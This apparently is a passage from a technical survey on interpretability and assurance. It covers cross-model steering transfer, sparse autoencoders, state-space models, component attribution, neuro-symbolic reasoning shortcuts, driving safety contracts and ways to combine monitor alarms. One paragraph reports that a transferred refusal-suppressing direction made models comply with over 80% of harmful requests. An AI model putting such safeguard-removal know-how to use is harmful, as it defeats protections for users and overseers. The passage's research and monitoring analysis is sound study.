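Here u_t holds the output weights for word t, and J is the Jacobian of the final layer with respect to an earlier one, averaged over many texts. To a first approximation, v_t is the direction at the earlier layer that most raises the score of word t.

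They computed these vectors for the same words in two models and subtracted each model's average. They then used a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brought the matching pairs closest together. If the models have different widths, the method first discards the directions that the rotation cannot match. Finally, they took the vectors for words they had not used in fitting, rotated them, and added them to the receiving model.

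For comparison, they also fitted a general linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, and steered the receiver with its own vector.

| Receiver | Measure | Rotation | Linear map | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Correlation with the own vector's side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 by definition |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model | Answers naming the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
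| SDXL, an image generator | Pictures showing the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the target's log odds | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs had almost no effect.

The language-model result covers 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, with 6,000 words for fitting and 300 for testing. Murphy and Brostow report that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering. That figure is the rotation's 0.78 divided by the linear map's 0.85, so it does not measure how much of the model's own steering survives.

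In the Qwen3-VL test, the vectors came from four language models, three of them trained only on text. The researchers subtracted the old object's vector from the new one's and added the result to the image patches. Adding "elephant" minus "dog", for example, made the model call a dog an elephant. With two dogs side by side, steering one half of the image changed the answer for that half 92% of the time. However, the same kind of vector also made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images and 38% on unrelated photographs. Part of the effect is therefore a push toward a particular answer regardless of what the image shows.

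The image classifiers are the strictest test of agreement between language and vision because they learned 1,000 numbered classes without their names. Steering them from a language model had 23% of the effect of their own vectors, and steering a language model from them had 20% of the effect of its own. A rise of 3.1 in the log odds is still large, since it multiplies the odds by about 20. But closely related classes also got two-thirds of that rise, so the rotated vector indicated a general category better than a particular class.

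The method also works between some different architectures. Among video classifiers that included transformers and a convolutional network, a rotated vector made the intended action the top prediction in 48–68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for shuffled pairs.

An adapter that rotates activations has a practical advantage over one that stretches them, because a rotation changes probes and steering vectors in the same way. Suppose an adapter doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), but a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.5, 2) to give the same reading. The probe and the steering vector had the same direction before the adapter, but are about 62 degrees apart after it.

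*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses maps in opposite directions for steering and probing. To steer model B with a vector from model A, it maps the vector from A to B. To use A's probe on B, it fits a map M from B's activations to A's. The equivalent probe on B is then Mᵀw, where w is the weight vector of A's probe.

Fitted maps don't always work across model families. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a fitted map transferred a refusal-suppressing direction from a small Llama model to two larger ones. The steered models complied with more than 80% of harmful requests. When the target was a Qwen model, compliance fell below 30% and varied widely between runs.

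A high success rate after transfer can also be misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models, in which translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of translated vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The models' own vectors gained only 2.3 points over the baseline, so there was little effect to transfer.

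### When an SAE needs retraining

An engineer can check an SAE in a changed model by measuring how well it rebuilds the new activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ|h − ĥ|² / Σ|h − μ|²

The sums are over many activations h, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h and μ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than replacing every activation with the average.

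Compressing a model can leave an SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) almost unchanged. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published SAEs to models with some weights set to zero. When half of Gemma 3 1B's weights were removed by Wanda, a method that considers both the weights and their inputs, the FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was less accurate from the start, and removing half the weights by size raised its FVU from 0.267 to 0.533. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that the original SAE did nearly as well on a Wanda-pruned Gemma 2 2B as a newly trained SAE.

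Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it is supposed to change what the model represents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original SAE, unchanged, to Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning on each of four tasks and examines which features changed. Because the SAE is fixed, any change must come from the model. But a feature may stop responding either because the model has lost the concept or because it now represents the concept in a slightly different direction. A newly trained SAE could help distinguish these cases.

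Engineers can also check reconstruction one input at a time. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to steer CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared vector space. When an image's FVU is too high, the system uses CLIP without steering. The check needs no labels, so it is convenient when the data changes.

### Retraining the adapter instead

Engineers can also keep the SAE and retrain the adapter to suit it. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* to interpret image patches with SAEs built for text, whose features already have labels. They kept the vision encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the linear adapter between them.

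Normally, developers train such an adapter to help the language model produce the right text. Kravets and colleagues added a second term to the training objective:

L = L_text + L_SAE

L_SAE is the average squared difference between the image tokens and the text SAE's reconstruction of them, measured at several layers of the language model, so training favours image tokens that the SAE can rebuild from features it learned from text.

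To test the labels, the researchers took the three most active features at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. For Gemma 2 2B with the DINOv2 vision encoder, the new training roughly tripled the rate of such matches on average. Without that training, image tokens in the Gemma models resembled text only in the last layers, and those in Llama 3.1 8B did not at any layer.

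They then steered the patches that contained an object to remove it from the model's description or replace it with another. They scored each attempt from 0 (failure) to 2 (a successful change without invented details) and averaged the scores over 100 images. The table shows results with Gemma 2 2B. Localisation accuracy is how often the patch that most strongly activated a feature was inside the matching object's box.

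| Vision encoder | Localisation accuracy | Removal, ordinary adapter | Removal, SAE-trained adapter | Replacement, ordinary adapter | Replacement, SAE-trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, steering almost always failed without the new adapter and often succeeded with it. The new adapter also did better than the best methods that steer the vision encoder with visual SAEs, which scored 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. With CLIP, the new training made both scores worse. CLIP learns to match whole images to captions, so a patch's vector may describe something elsewhere in the picture. Steering only the object's patches would then miss much of the information about the object.

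Even with DINOv2, 49 of the 100 removals added details not in the image. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there.

The method also changes the system it is meant to explain. Benchmark results were generally slightly worse for Gemma 2 2B and mostly better for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer can accept such changes while building a model, but an auditor explaining a model already in use cannot, because the retrained version may represent images differently from the one in use.

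DINOv2 produced the best results here, but Murphy and Brostow's method failed on it. In their test, DINOv2 encoders with simple linear classifiers agreed with language models less than a baseline with random layers. CLIP's vision encoder also lost its agreement after the researchers statistically removed the part explained by its text encoder. They suggest that their method needs a model trained all the way through to meaningful outputs. A trained adapter may therefore still work where a fitted rotation fails.

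### State-space and hybrid models

Some interpretability tools depend on parts that only certain architectures have. Many tools for transformers, for example, read the attention weights. A state-space model such as Mamba has none. It carries a running state s from token to token:

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t, y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, y_t is the output, and A, B and C are matrices. In Mamba, the matrices depend on the token, partly through a learned step size that controls how strongly the new input changes the state. A hybrid model contains both attention and state-space layers.

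A tool that relies on attention weights fails here, but engineers can derive a substitute. Repeatedly inserting the first equation into itself shows that token i contributes C_t A_t ⋯ A_{i+1} B_i x_i to the output at token t. For example, if A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, a token contributes its full value to its own output, half to the next one and a quarter to the one after that. *LaTIM* (2025) reconstructs token-to-token contributions for both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

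Relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output score among the inputs, also needs new rules for Mamba. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) attributes the difficulty to Mamba's activation function, its selective state updates and the gate that multiplies their output.

Probes and steering vectors seem to adapt more easily because they need only activations. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba 7B, using harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the step size and 0.99 on the layer's output, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used only surface wording. A single rotation also mapped a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, where it still controlled refusals.

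Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers, so this result does not show that one tool will work throughout a hybrid. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) extends a steering method from Mamba to other state-space models but does not establish whether the method works for other architectures.

If a hybrid's layers all write to one residual stream, engineers can train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on that stream in the usual way. An attention map is less reliable because it covers only the attention layers. Information from an early token could reach the output through the state-space layers without appearing on the map.

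### Reading a concept and causing behaviour with it

A probe can read information that the next block ignores, but steering with that information has no effect on the output.

Even within one network, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ. With Δμ = (1, 1), uncorrelated coordinates and variances of 1 and 4, this direction is (1, 0.25). The probe gives less weight to the second coordinate because it is noisier. But that noise does not make the coordinate less important to later layers, so steering along (1, 1) may work better.

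*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports this pattern in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers compared a range of directions for separating questions that a model answers correctly from those it declines or gets wrong. The best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for probing were. But the models declined most of the questions they didn't answer correctly, so the directions may reflect declining more than wrong answers.

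An SAE can have a similar problem, because the features that reconstruct an activation best may not be the ones that matter for the task. When Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified an image's active features, CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, rose from 64.0% to 68.1%. When they replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, accuracy on another dataset fell by up to 26 points.

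They also tested how much a better choice of features could help. For each image, they retrieved similar images with known labels and used the differences between matching and non-matching ones to choose the steering direction. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 85.4%, which they present as evidence that useful features exist but are hard to select. Steering with the retrieved images but without the SAE reached 84.1%. When CLIP's predicted labels replaced the known ones, accuracy was 79.1% with the SAE and 79.0% without it. Most of the gain therefore came from the retrieved images and did not depend on the SAE or on known labels.

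## Can explanations and guarantees for the parts be combined into one for the whole?

Suppose an agentic system fails, and an engineer has a saliency map from its vision network (a picture marking the pixels that most influenced the output), the attention weights of its language model and a log of its tool calls. Zhu and colleagues argue that the engineer can't combine these to find the source of the failure, even though such methods work well on single components.

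They give three reasons. First, pixels, tokens and logged actions have no common unit. Second, errors surface late. A perception mistake at step t might restrict the reasoning at t+2, change the choice of tool at t+4 and cause a visible failure only at t+7. Third, when a system serves many users at once, failures can produce thousands of component explanations, with no easy way to tell a bad decision from a shortage of shared resources.

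The paper takes a position and reports no experiment, so small cases are a useful test of its argument. The lack of a common unit is probably the easiest problem to overcome. An engineer can replace one component's output, run the rest of the system and record how the success rate changes. That change has the same unit whether the component handles pixels or text, but the size of the change depends on what the other components are doing.

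### Shapley values for components

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this dependence by averaging over all combinations. Let N be the set of n components and v(S) the system's success rate when only the components in S are present. Component i receives

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the average amount that component i adds as the components join one at a time, across all possible orders. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies the same idea to the input features of a single model.

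Zhu and colleagues object that most of these combinations can't run. A planner that needs camera data has no defined success rate without a vision network. The engineer could count every such case as a failure, but the scores would show little about which component causes the failures. Suppose a vision network, a planner and a controller together succeed 90% of the time, and no smaller group succeeds at all. Only the last component to join then adds anything. Each component is last in a third of the joining orders, so each receives 30 percentage points, even if the vision network causes nearly all the failures.

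The usual solution is to replace a missing component with a simple substitute, called a baseline. Every combination can then run, but the values depend on the baseline chosen. The invented system below has a retriever and a language model. The language model's baseline is an older model, and the two right-hand columns use different baselines for the retriever.

| Retriever | Language model | Success if the baseline returns random documents | Success if the baseline is keyword search |
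|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Older | 10% | 45% |
| Current | Older | 50% | 50% |
| Baseline | Current | 20% | 70% |
| Current | Current | 80% | 80% |

With random documents as the baseline, the retriever contributes 40 points if it is added before the current language model and 60 if it is added after, so its value is the average, 50. The language model's value is 20. With keyword search as the baseline, the retriever's value drops to 7.5 and the language model's rises to 27.5. The comparison with random documents measures how much the system needs relevant documents. A team deciding whether to keep paying for its retriever needs the comparison with keyword search.

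For a failed run, the engineer can instead let v(S) be 1 if correcting the components in S would have made the run succeed. In the earlier parcel example, a search agent reported the wrong weight and a verifier approved it. Correcting either one would have been enough, so each receives half the responsibility and the other components receive none. The engineer no longer has to choose between the two labelling conventions, but does have to define "correcting" a component. The calculator, for example, had multiplied the wrong weight correctly. If correcting a component means giving it the right output for the input it actually received, the calculator gets no responsibility. If it means giving it the output from a perfect run, then correcting the calculator or the final writer would also have made the run succeed, and the search agent, calculator, verifier and writer each get a quarter.

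These values are based on the final outcome, so a mistake counts even if it surfaces many steps later. They identify the component but not the step. Calculating them exactly for n components requires testing 2ⁿ configurations, which is 64 for six components and about a million for twenty, and a system with a language model needs several runs of each. Engineers can instead sample the orders in which components are added and accept some error.

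### Explaining the rule first

When the last component is a logic program, software can work out exactly which of its inputs the decision needed. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain systems in which a neural network reads several inputs and a logic program reasons about the results. Its method looks for abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the decision whatever values the other inputs take.

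In one of their examples, the system compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. The network reads each of the six digits separately. Call the digits of the first number a, b and c, and those of the second x, y and z. The explanation has three steps:

1. Explain the symbolic decision. Software assumes the opposite, 4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z, and searches for the smallest set of digit readings that contradicts it. The readings a = 0 and x = 1 are enough, because the first number is then at most 3 and the second at least 4.
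2. Explain those two readings. For each image, a program that can prove properties of neural networks finds a minimal set of pixels that fixes the network's reading. It considers the pixels one at a time, starting with dark ones near the edge, and drops those that the proof doesn't need.
3. Join the two sets of pixels.

The other four images do not appear in the explanation. This method uses the rule only to determine which neural outputs need explaining. It never adds a pixel score to a rule, so it avoids the problem of units.

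The researchers tested the method on six tasks that involved comparing binary numbers, matching strings of digits to a pattern and finding shortest paths on a small Pacman grid. On the grid, the rules needed about 18% of the cells on average.

| Method | Average share of pixels in the explanation | Average time, from fastest to slowest task |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then a proof for each image | 16% | 50 seconds to 8 minutes |
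| Rule first, then SHAP for each image | 18% | About 1 second |
| SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic system | 7% | 9 minutes to 21 hours |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 60% | 4 seconds to 5 minutes |

The fairest comparison is between 18% and 60%, since both figures come from SHAP, but the systems differ in more than structure. The purely neural networks were much larger, and their accuracy on the Pacman task was 89%, compared with 100% for the neuro-symbolic system.

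A short explanation is also not necessarily a good one. SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic system gave the shortest explanations, but Paul and colleagues dismissed them because the pixels in them were scattered over all the images. They based this judgment on examples and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

The proofs are the part least likely to work on larger systems. The network that read the digits had only two hidden layers of ten nodes, and the purely neural alternatives were already too large for the proof software. The method also requires the network to process each input independently, which a language model that reads all its documents together does not do. Without that independence, the joined explanation may include more than it needs.

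Even when the network is too large for proofs, the symbolic step narrows down what an engineer has to check. If a payment program rejects an invoice because the classifier labelled it "unsigned", the engineer needs to check only that label, not the classifier's readings of the date and the amount.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

An explanation of this kind assumes that the network's concepts mean what their names suggest. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network has swapped the two concepts. The car still stops at a red light, but the explanation wrongly gives a pedestrian as the reason.

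| Scene | What the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (correct) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) |

A neuro-symbolic system can give accurate answers that obey its rules even though its network has learned the wrong concepts, a problem called a reasoning shortcut. For example, a self-driving car might always act correctly, but when it stops for a red light, the explanation from its rules is that there was a pedestrian. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that such shortcuts can persist even if the training data contain every combination of concepts, because a network with the right concepts and one with the wrong concepts give the same answer on every example.

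The problem arises when developers train the network through the rule, using labels only for the final action. It becomes dangerous when they reuse the concepts for another task. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, and so drives on if the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light.

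Their main theorem counts the possible shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α a function from the true concepts to the ones the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an action. The number of functions α that fit the training data perfectly is

Σ over α of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that the image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the action. One of the functions is always the correct one, and all the others are shortcuts.

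The network must report "neither" in an empty scene, because any other report would make the car stop. In each of the other three scenes, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both. That gives 3³ = 27 functions that fit, of which 26 are shortcuts. If developers also train the network on the ambulance's emergency rule, which is to stop only for pedestrians, only 4 functions fit. The network can then no longer swap red lights and pedestrians, but it can still report both when there is only a pedestrian.

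By the same count, the binary-number example has no such shortcut. One network reads every digit, so it could read them correctly, swap 0 and 1, or always report the same digit. Only the correct reading gives the right answer to every comparison.

### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on tasks where the data covered every combination of concepts. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the trained networks learned a shortcut. None did when the researchers forced each predicted concept to depend only on its own true concept, a property called disentanglement. For the digits, using one network to read each image separately is enough to ensure this property. For the car, disentanglement would require a red-light detector that reacts only to the traffic light, which is harder to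 arrange when both concepts appear in the same image.

Disentanglement was not enough when the data were incomplete. With only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in training, one system had an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums and 0.2% for the digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits, so the network had consistently mislabeled them. Adding labels for some of the digits and a penalty that spreads predictions over more concepts raised the digit score to 98.6% in one system but only 41.5% in another. In a separate experiment, all three systems scored above 98% when trained on sums and products together, but 0% when trained on sums alone.

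The team also used real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. A system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. A network trained on the concept labels alone also reached only about 60% for concepts, so some of the remaining error probably comes from difficult scenes or poor labels.

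Developers can check for some shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a logic solver to check whether any assignment of names to concepts other than the correct one also satisfies the rules. In one example, a network must tell apart the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the images of 0 and 3 sum to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. Labelling the image of 1 leaves two of them (the paper reports four, but listing them gives two), and labelling the image of 0 as well leaves only the correct one.

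Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every problem.

The check can also miss shortcuts if it considers only one-to-one assignments. In one of the paper's examples, the rules are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and only the correct one-to-one assignment satisfies them. But a network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, also gets every sum right. The algorithm can search for such assignments too, and developers should have it do so unless something in the design prevents two concepts from getting the same name.

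Other proposed remedies change the architecture. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and constraints in a single matrix and train the network through it. They report that the way engineers connect the rules to the network strongly affects which shortcuts it learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a neuro-symbolic design based on prototypes. No remedy has yet proved reliable across systems, so it seems safest to label at least a sample of the concepts and measure their accuracy separately from that of the final answers.

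This matters for steering as well as explanation. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists intervention, debugging and formal verification among the uses impaired when a concept's meaning is unclear. If an engineer turned off the concept "red light" in the car with swapped concepts, the car would stop responding to pedestrians.

A person can sometimes spot the swap from a pixel explanation. If the rule's explanation is "pedestrian" but the highlighted pixels belong to a traffic light, the two contradict each other. This works only if someone looks at the pixels and can recognise what they show.

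### Combining guarantees

Engineers can also combine components' guarantees without explaining how the components work. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this by linking the components' interface contracts. If the first component's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption, the second's guarantee holds for the pair.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second. Its controller needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop. The contracts might be:

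- **Detector.** Assumes daylight and a clean lens. Guarantees at least one detection in any 20 consecutive frames that show an obstacle within 60 metres.
- **Controller.** Assumes a detection at least 30 metres before the obstacle. Guarantees that the car stops in time.

The car takes two seconds to travel from 60 to 30 metres, and a camera recording ten frames a second captures 20 in that time. The detector's guarantee therefore satisfies the controller's assumption, and the car will stop if it is daylight and the lens is clean.

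The deduction is valid, but nobody can prove the detector's guarantee. Engineers usually have a test result instead, such as a correct detection in 99% of frames. If errors were independent and the controller needed a correct detection in each of 100 frames, it would get them only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With the contracts above, it needs one detection in 20 frames, and the chance of missing all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

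Neither figure is reliable, because errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. Suppose one obstacle in a hundred has an unusual shape that the detector misses in every frame, and the detector never misses the others. Its accuracy per frame is still 99%. All 100 frames are now correct in 99% of approaches, but the car hits one obstacle in a hundred. An accuracy of 99% per frame is therefore consistent with both almost perfect safety and frequent crashes.

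Feedback adds another form of dependence. A missed detection delays braking, so the car is closer and faster in the next frame than it would have been. That frame might not resemble any image in the test set, so the detector's accuracy on it could differ from its test accuracy.

Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) say the difficulty arises because learned components are black boxes, while methods for assuring safety depend on simplified descriptions that engineers can combine. They suggest describing a vision component by its errors, most simply with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. The table doesn't record when errors occur, so it treats a miss that lasts two seconds the same as 20 separate misses. They also mention models whose error rates depend on a changing state, which can distinguish the two cases.

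### Working backward from a crash

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses assume-guarantee reasoning to work out which sequences of errors a driving system can tolerate. The method, MoSAFE, starts with a dangerous outcome and works back through the system one component at a time. In the paper's main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle.

1. **Find the dangerous braking failures.** The model includes the car's motion and a braking policy that keeps recalculating from the current speed and distance. Harder braking can therefore make up for a short interruption. The researchers calculated that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds could not cause a crash, however they were spread over the approach. An interruption of more than 3.57 seconds could cause one in the highest severity class.
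2. **Go back through the tracker.** The tracker is conventional software that keeps an object in memory for a few frames after the detector loses it. It can hide missed detections but never adds any. With ten frames a second, fewer than 19 missed frames in the 150-frame approach therefore can't cause a crash.
3. **Stop at the detector.** Nobody can calculate which images a neural detector will miss. Engineers instead estimate from test data how often it misses 19 or more frames in one approach, separately for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather.

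The detector must now meet a limit on how often dangerous sequences occur, instead of an accuracy target for each frame. A test that counts whole sequences accounts for errors that depend on one another, although recorded drives may still differ from what the car's sensors would record after braking late. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous sequence occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 approaches, engineers need about 30,000 test approaches without one.

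The researchers compared the method with a real automated driving system in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to that system, it predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They then made the detector miss between 23 and 27 consecutive frames at the worst moment and ran each case 100 times. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed the car accelerates as hard as possible whenever it isn't braking.

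Czarnecki and Kuwajima then use 24 missed frames as the dangerous number in their example safety argument. This gives up part of the guarantee, because the model covers only up to 16 missed frames and the rest depends on simulation. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3%.

The method can combine errors from several components too. Suppose the car may also underestimate its own speed, which makes it brake too gently. The researchers first set a limit below which speed errors count as normal, then recalculate how many missed detections the car can tolerate when speed errors are at that limit. The chance of dangerous braking is then approximately

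P(dangerous braking) ≈ P(too many missed detections) + P(speed error beyond the limit)

They derive this sum by assuming that the two kinds of error are independent and rare. Without independence, the sum is still an upper bound, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Both components can be measured by the probability of a dangerous event here only because engineers first worked out how each error affects braking.

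### Systems made mostly of neural networks

MoSAFE's backward steps went through a braking policy and a tracker, both written as ordinary code. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that this part of the method does not apply to systems made mainly of neural networks, even when the networks are divided into modules. Such modules often pass each other vectors that people can't interpret, so an engineer can't write a condition such as "fewer than 19 missed detections" for the interface. A decoder can extract some readable information from the vectors, but the next module may also use information that the decoder leaves out.

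The first step works for any design because it concerns only the car's behaviour. For a car run by a single large network, engineers can calculate which braking interruptions are dangerous and measure how often they occur. But they can't divide that limit among the network's modules and test each one separately. The researchers expect the full method to remain usable when a system mixes neural networks with differentiable versions of classical algorithms, whose interfaces keep their meaning. They also warn that complicated conventional code or traffic can make the calculation too difficult, so that engineers have to use simulation instead.

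A similar limit probably applies to language-model agents. If an agent's last component is a payment tool written in ordinary code, engineers can derive exactly which tool calls would pay the wrong account. They can measure how often the model produces such calls, or have a supervisor block them, as a later section describes. But they can't derive which documents in the model's context would lead it to produce one.

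## How should warnings from several components be combined?

Suppose a system has twenty monitors, one for each component, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. If their errors are independent, at least one monitor raises a false alarm in about 18% of normal runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). If nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, the figure could be as low as 1%, if all twenty monitors raise false alarms on the same runs, or as high as 20%, if no two ever do.

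The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each monitor. If each of 20 monitors has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, at most 1% of normal runs will have a false alarm, whether or not their errors are independent. But the monitors then miss more faults. Suppose a monitor's scores in normal runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To lower its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05%, its threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.29. The monitor would detect a fault that adds 3 to the score 75% of the time with the lower threshold, but only 39% of the time with the higher one.

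Operators could instead wait for two warnings before they act. If the monitors' errors are independent, two or more monitors raise false alarms together in 1.7% of normal runs. That figure could be as high as 10% if the false alarms came in pairs. Operators would also miss a fault that affects only one component.

Measuring the dependence between monitors is usually better than guessing it. Engineers can compute one combined score for each normal run and set a threshold on those scores, as they would for a single probe. The threshold then accounts for any dependence because the scores already reflect it.

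### Sums and maxima

Scores from different components first need a common scale. A retriever's drift statistic and a language model's probe score have different units, but engineers can subtract each one's average in normal runs and divide by its standard deviation.

Suppose four scores on this scale are independent and standard normal when nothing is wrong. We can combine them by taking the highest score or by using the normalised sum, which adds the scores and divides by √4 so that the result is again standard normal. In the table, p is the share of runs with nothing wrong that would give a value at least as high.

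| Scores | Normalised sum | p for the sum | Highest score | p for the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 0.005 |

With a limit of 1% on false alarms, the sum flags the run with four slightly raised scores and misses the run with one very high score. The maximum does the opposite. Both patterns are plausible, since a corrupted input may disturb every component a little, while a broken sensor may disturb only one. Using both rules together still misses the second run, though narrowly. To keep the total at 1%, each rule gets a limit of 0.5%, and the run's exact p under the maximum is 0.0054.

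The sum also produces more false alarms when the scores are correlated, as they would be if unusually long but harmless requests raised all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms for independent scores would give 7%.

### Searching over groups of components

The generalised likelihood-ratio test (GLRT) is a standard way to build a rule when nobody knows which components a fault affects. It compares how well the scores fit the best explanation that involves a fault with how well they fit normal operation:

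Λ = [max over G and θ of p(s | a fault affects group G, with details θ)] / p(s | no fault)

Here s is the list of scores, G is a group of components, and θ covers unknown details such as the size of the disturbance. Suppose a fault raises every score in the group by the same unknown amount. For a group of k components, the best-fitting amount is the group's average score, and log Λ is then half the square of the group's sum divided by √k. The test therefore only has to compare the k highest scores for each possible k:

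T = max over k of (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) / √k

where s₍₁₎ is the highest score, s₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. T is 3 for both runs in the table, so the test treats them as equally suspicious.

Searching every group makes false alarms more likely. Four components form 15 possible groups, so chance alone could give a T of 3 or more in up to 2% of normal runs, compared with 0.1% for a test that looked only at the right group. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that nobody has shown any single test to be the most powerful against every possible group, and they think such a test is unlikely to exist. The best rule depends on how many components a fault affects and how strongly.

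### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor that checks every step has the same problem as twenty monitors that check once. With a 1% false-positive rate per step, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of normal runs of 100 independent steps. A sequential test takes the repeated checks into account. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), where ℓ_t = log(g(x_t) / f(x_t))

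*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) uses f for the distribution of the scores before a change and g for the distribution after it. Each score x_t has a log-likelihood ratio ℓ_t = log(g(x_t)/f(x_t)). The running total W starts at 0, adds ℓ_t at each step, and is reset to 0 if it becomes negative. The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold h. If the scores are standard normal and a fault raises their average to 1, then ℓ_t = x_t − 0.5. For the scores 0.3, −0.6, 1.4, 1.9, 0.8, 1.7 and 1.2, W is 0, 0, 0.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.8 and 4.5. With h = 4, the alarm sounds at the seventh step, although no single score reached 2.

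Engineers usually measure how often such a test raises false alarms by its average run length, which *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) defines as the expected time before an alarm when nothing has changed. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM has an average run length of about 340 steps and detects the fault about 8 steps after it begins. A rule that judged each score separately would take about 25 steps to detect the fault with the same rate of false alarms.

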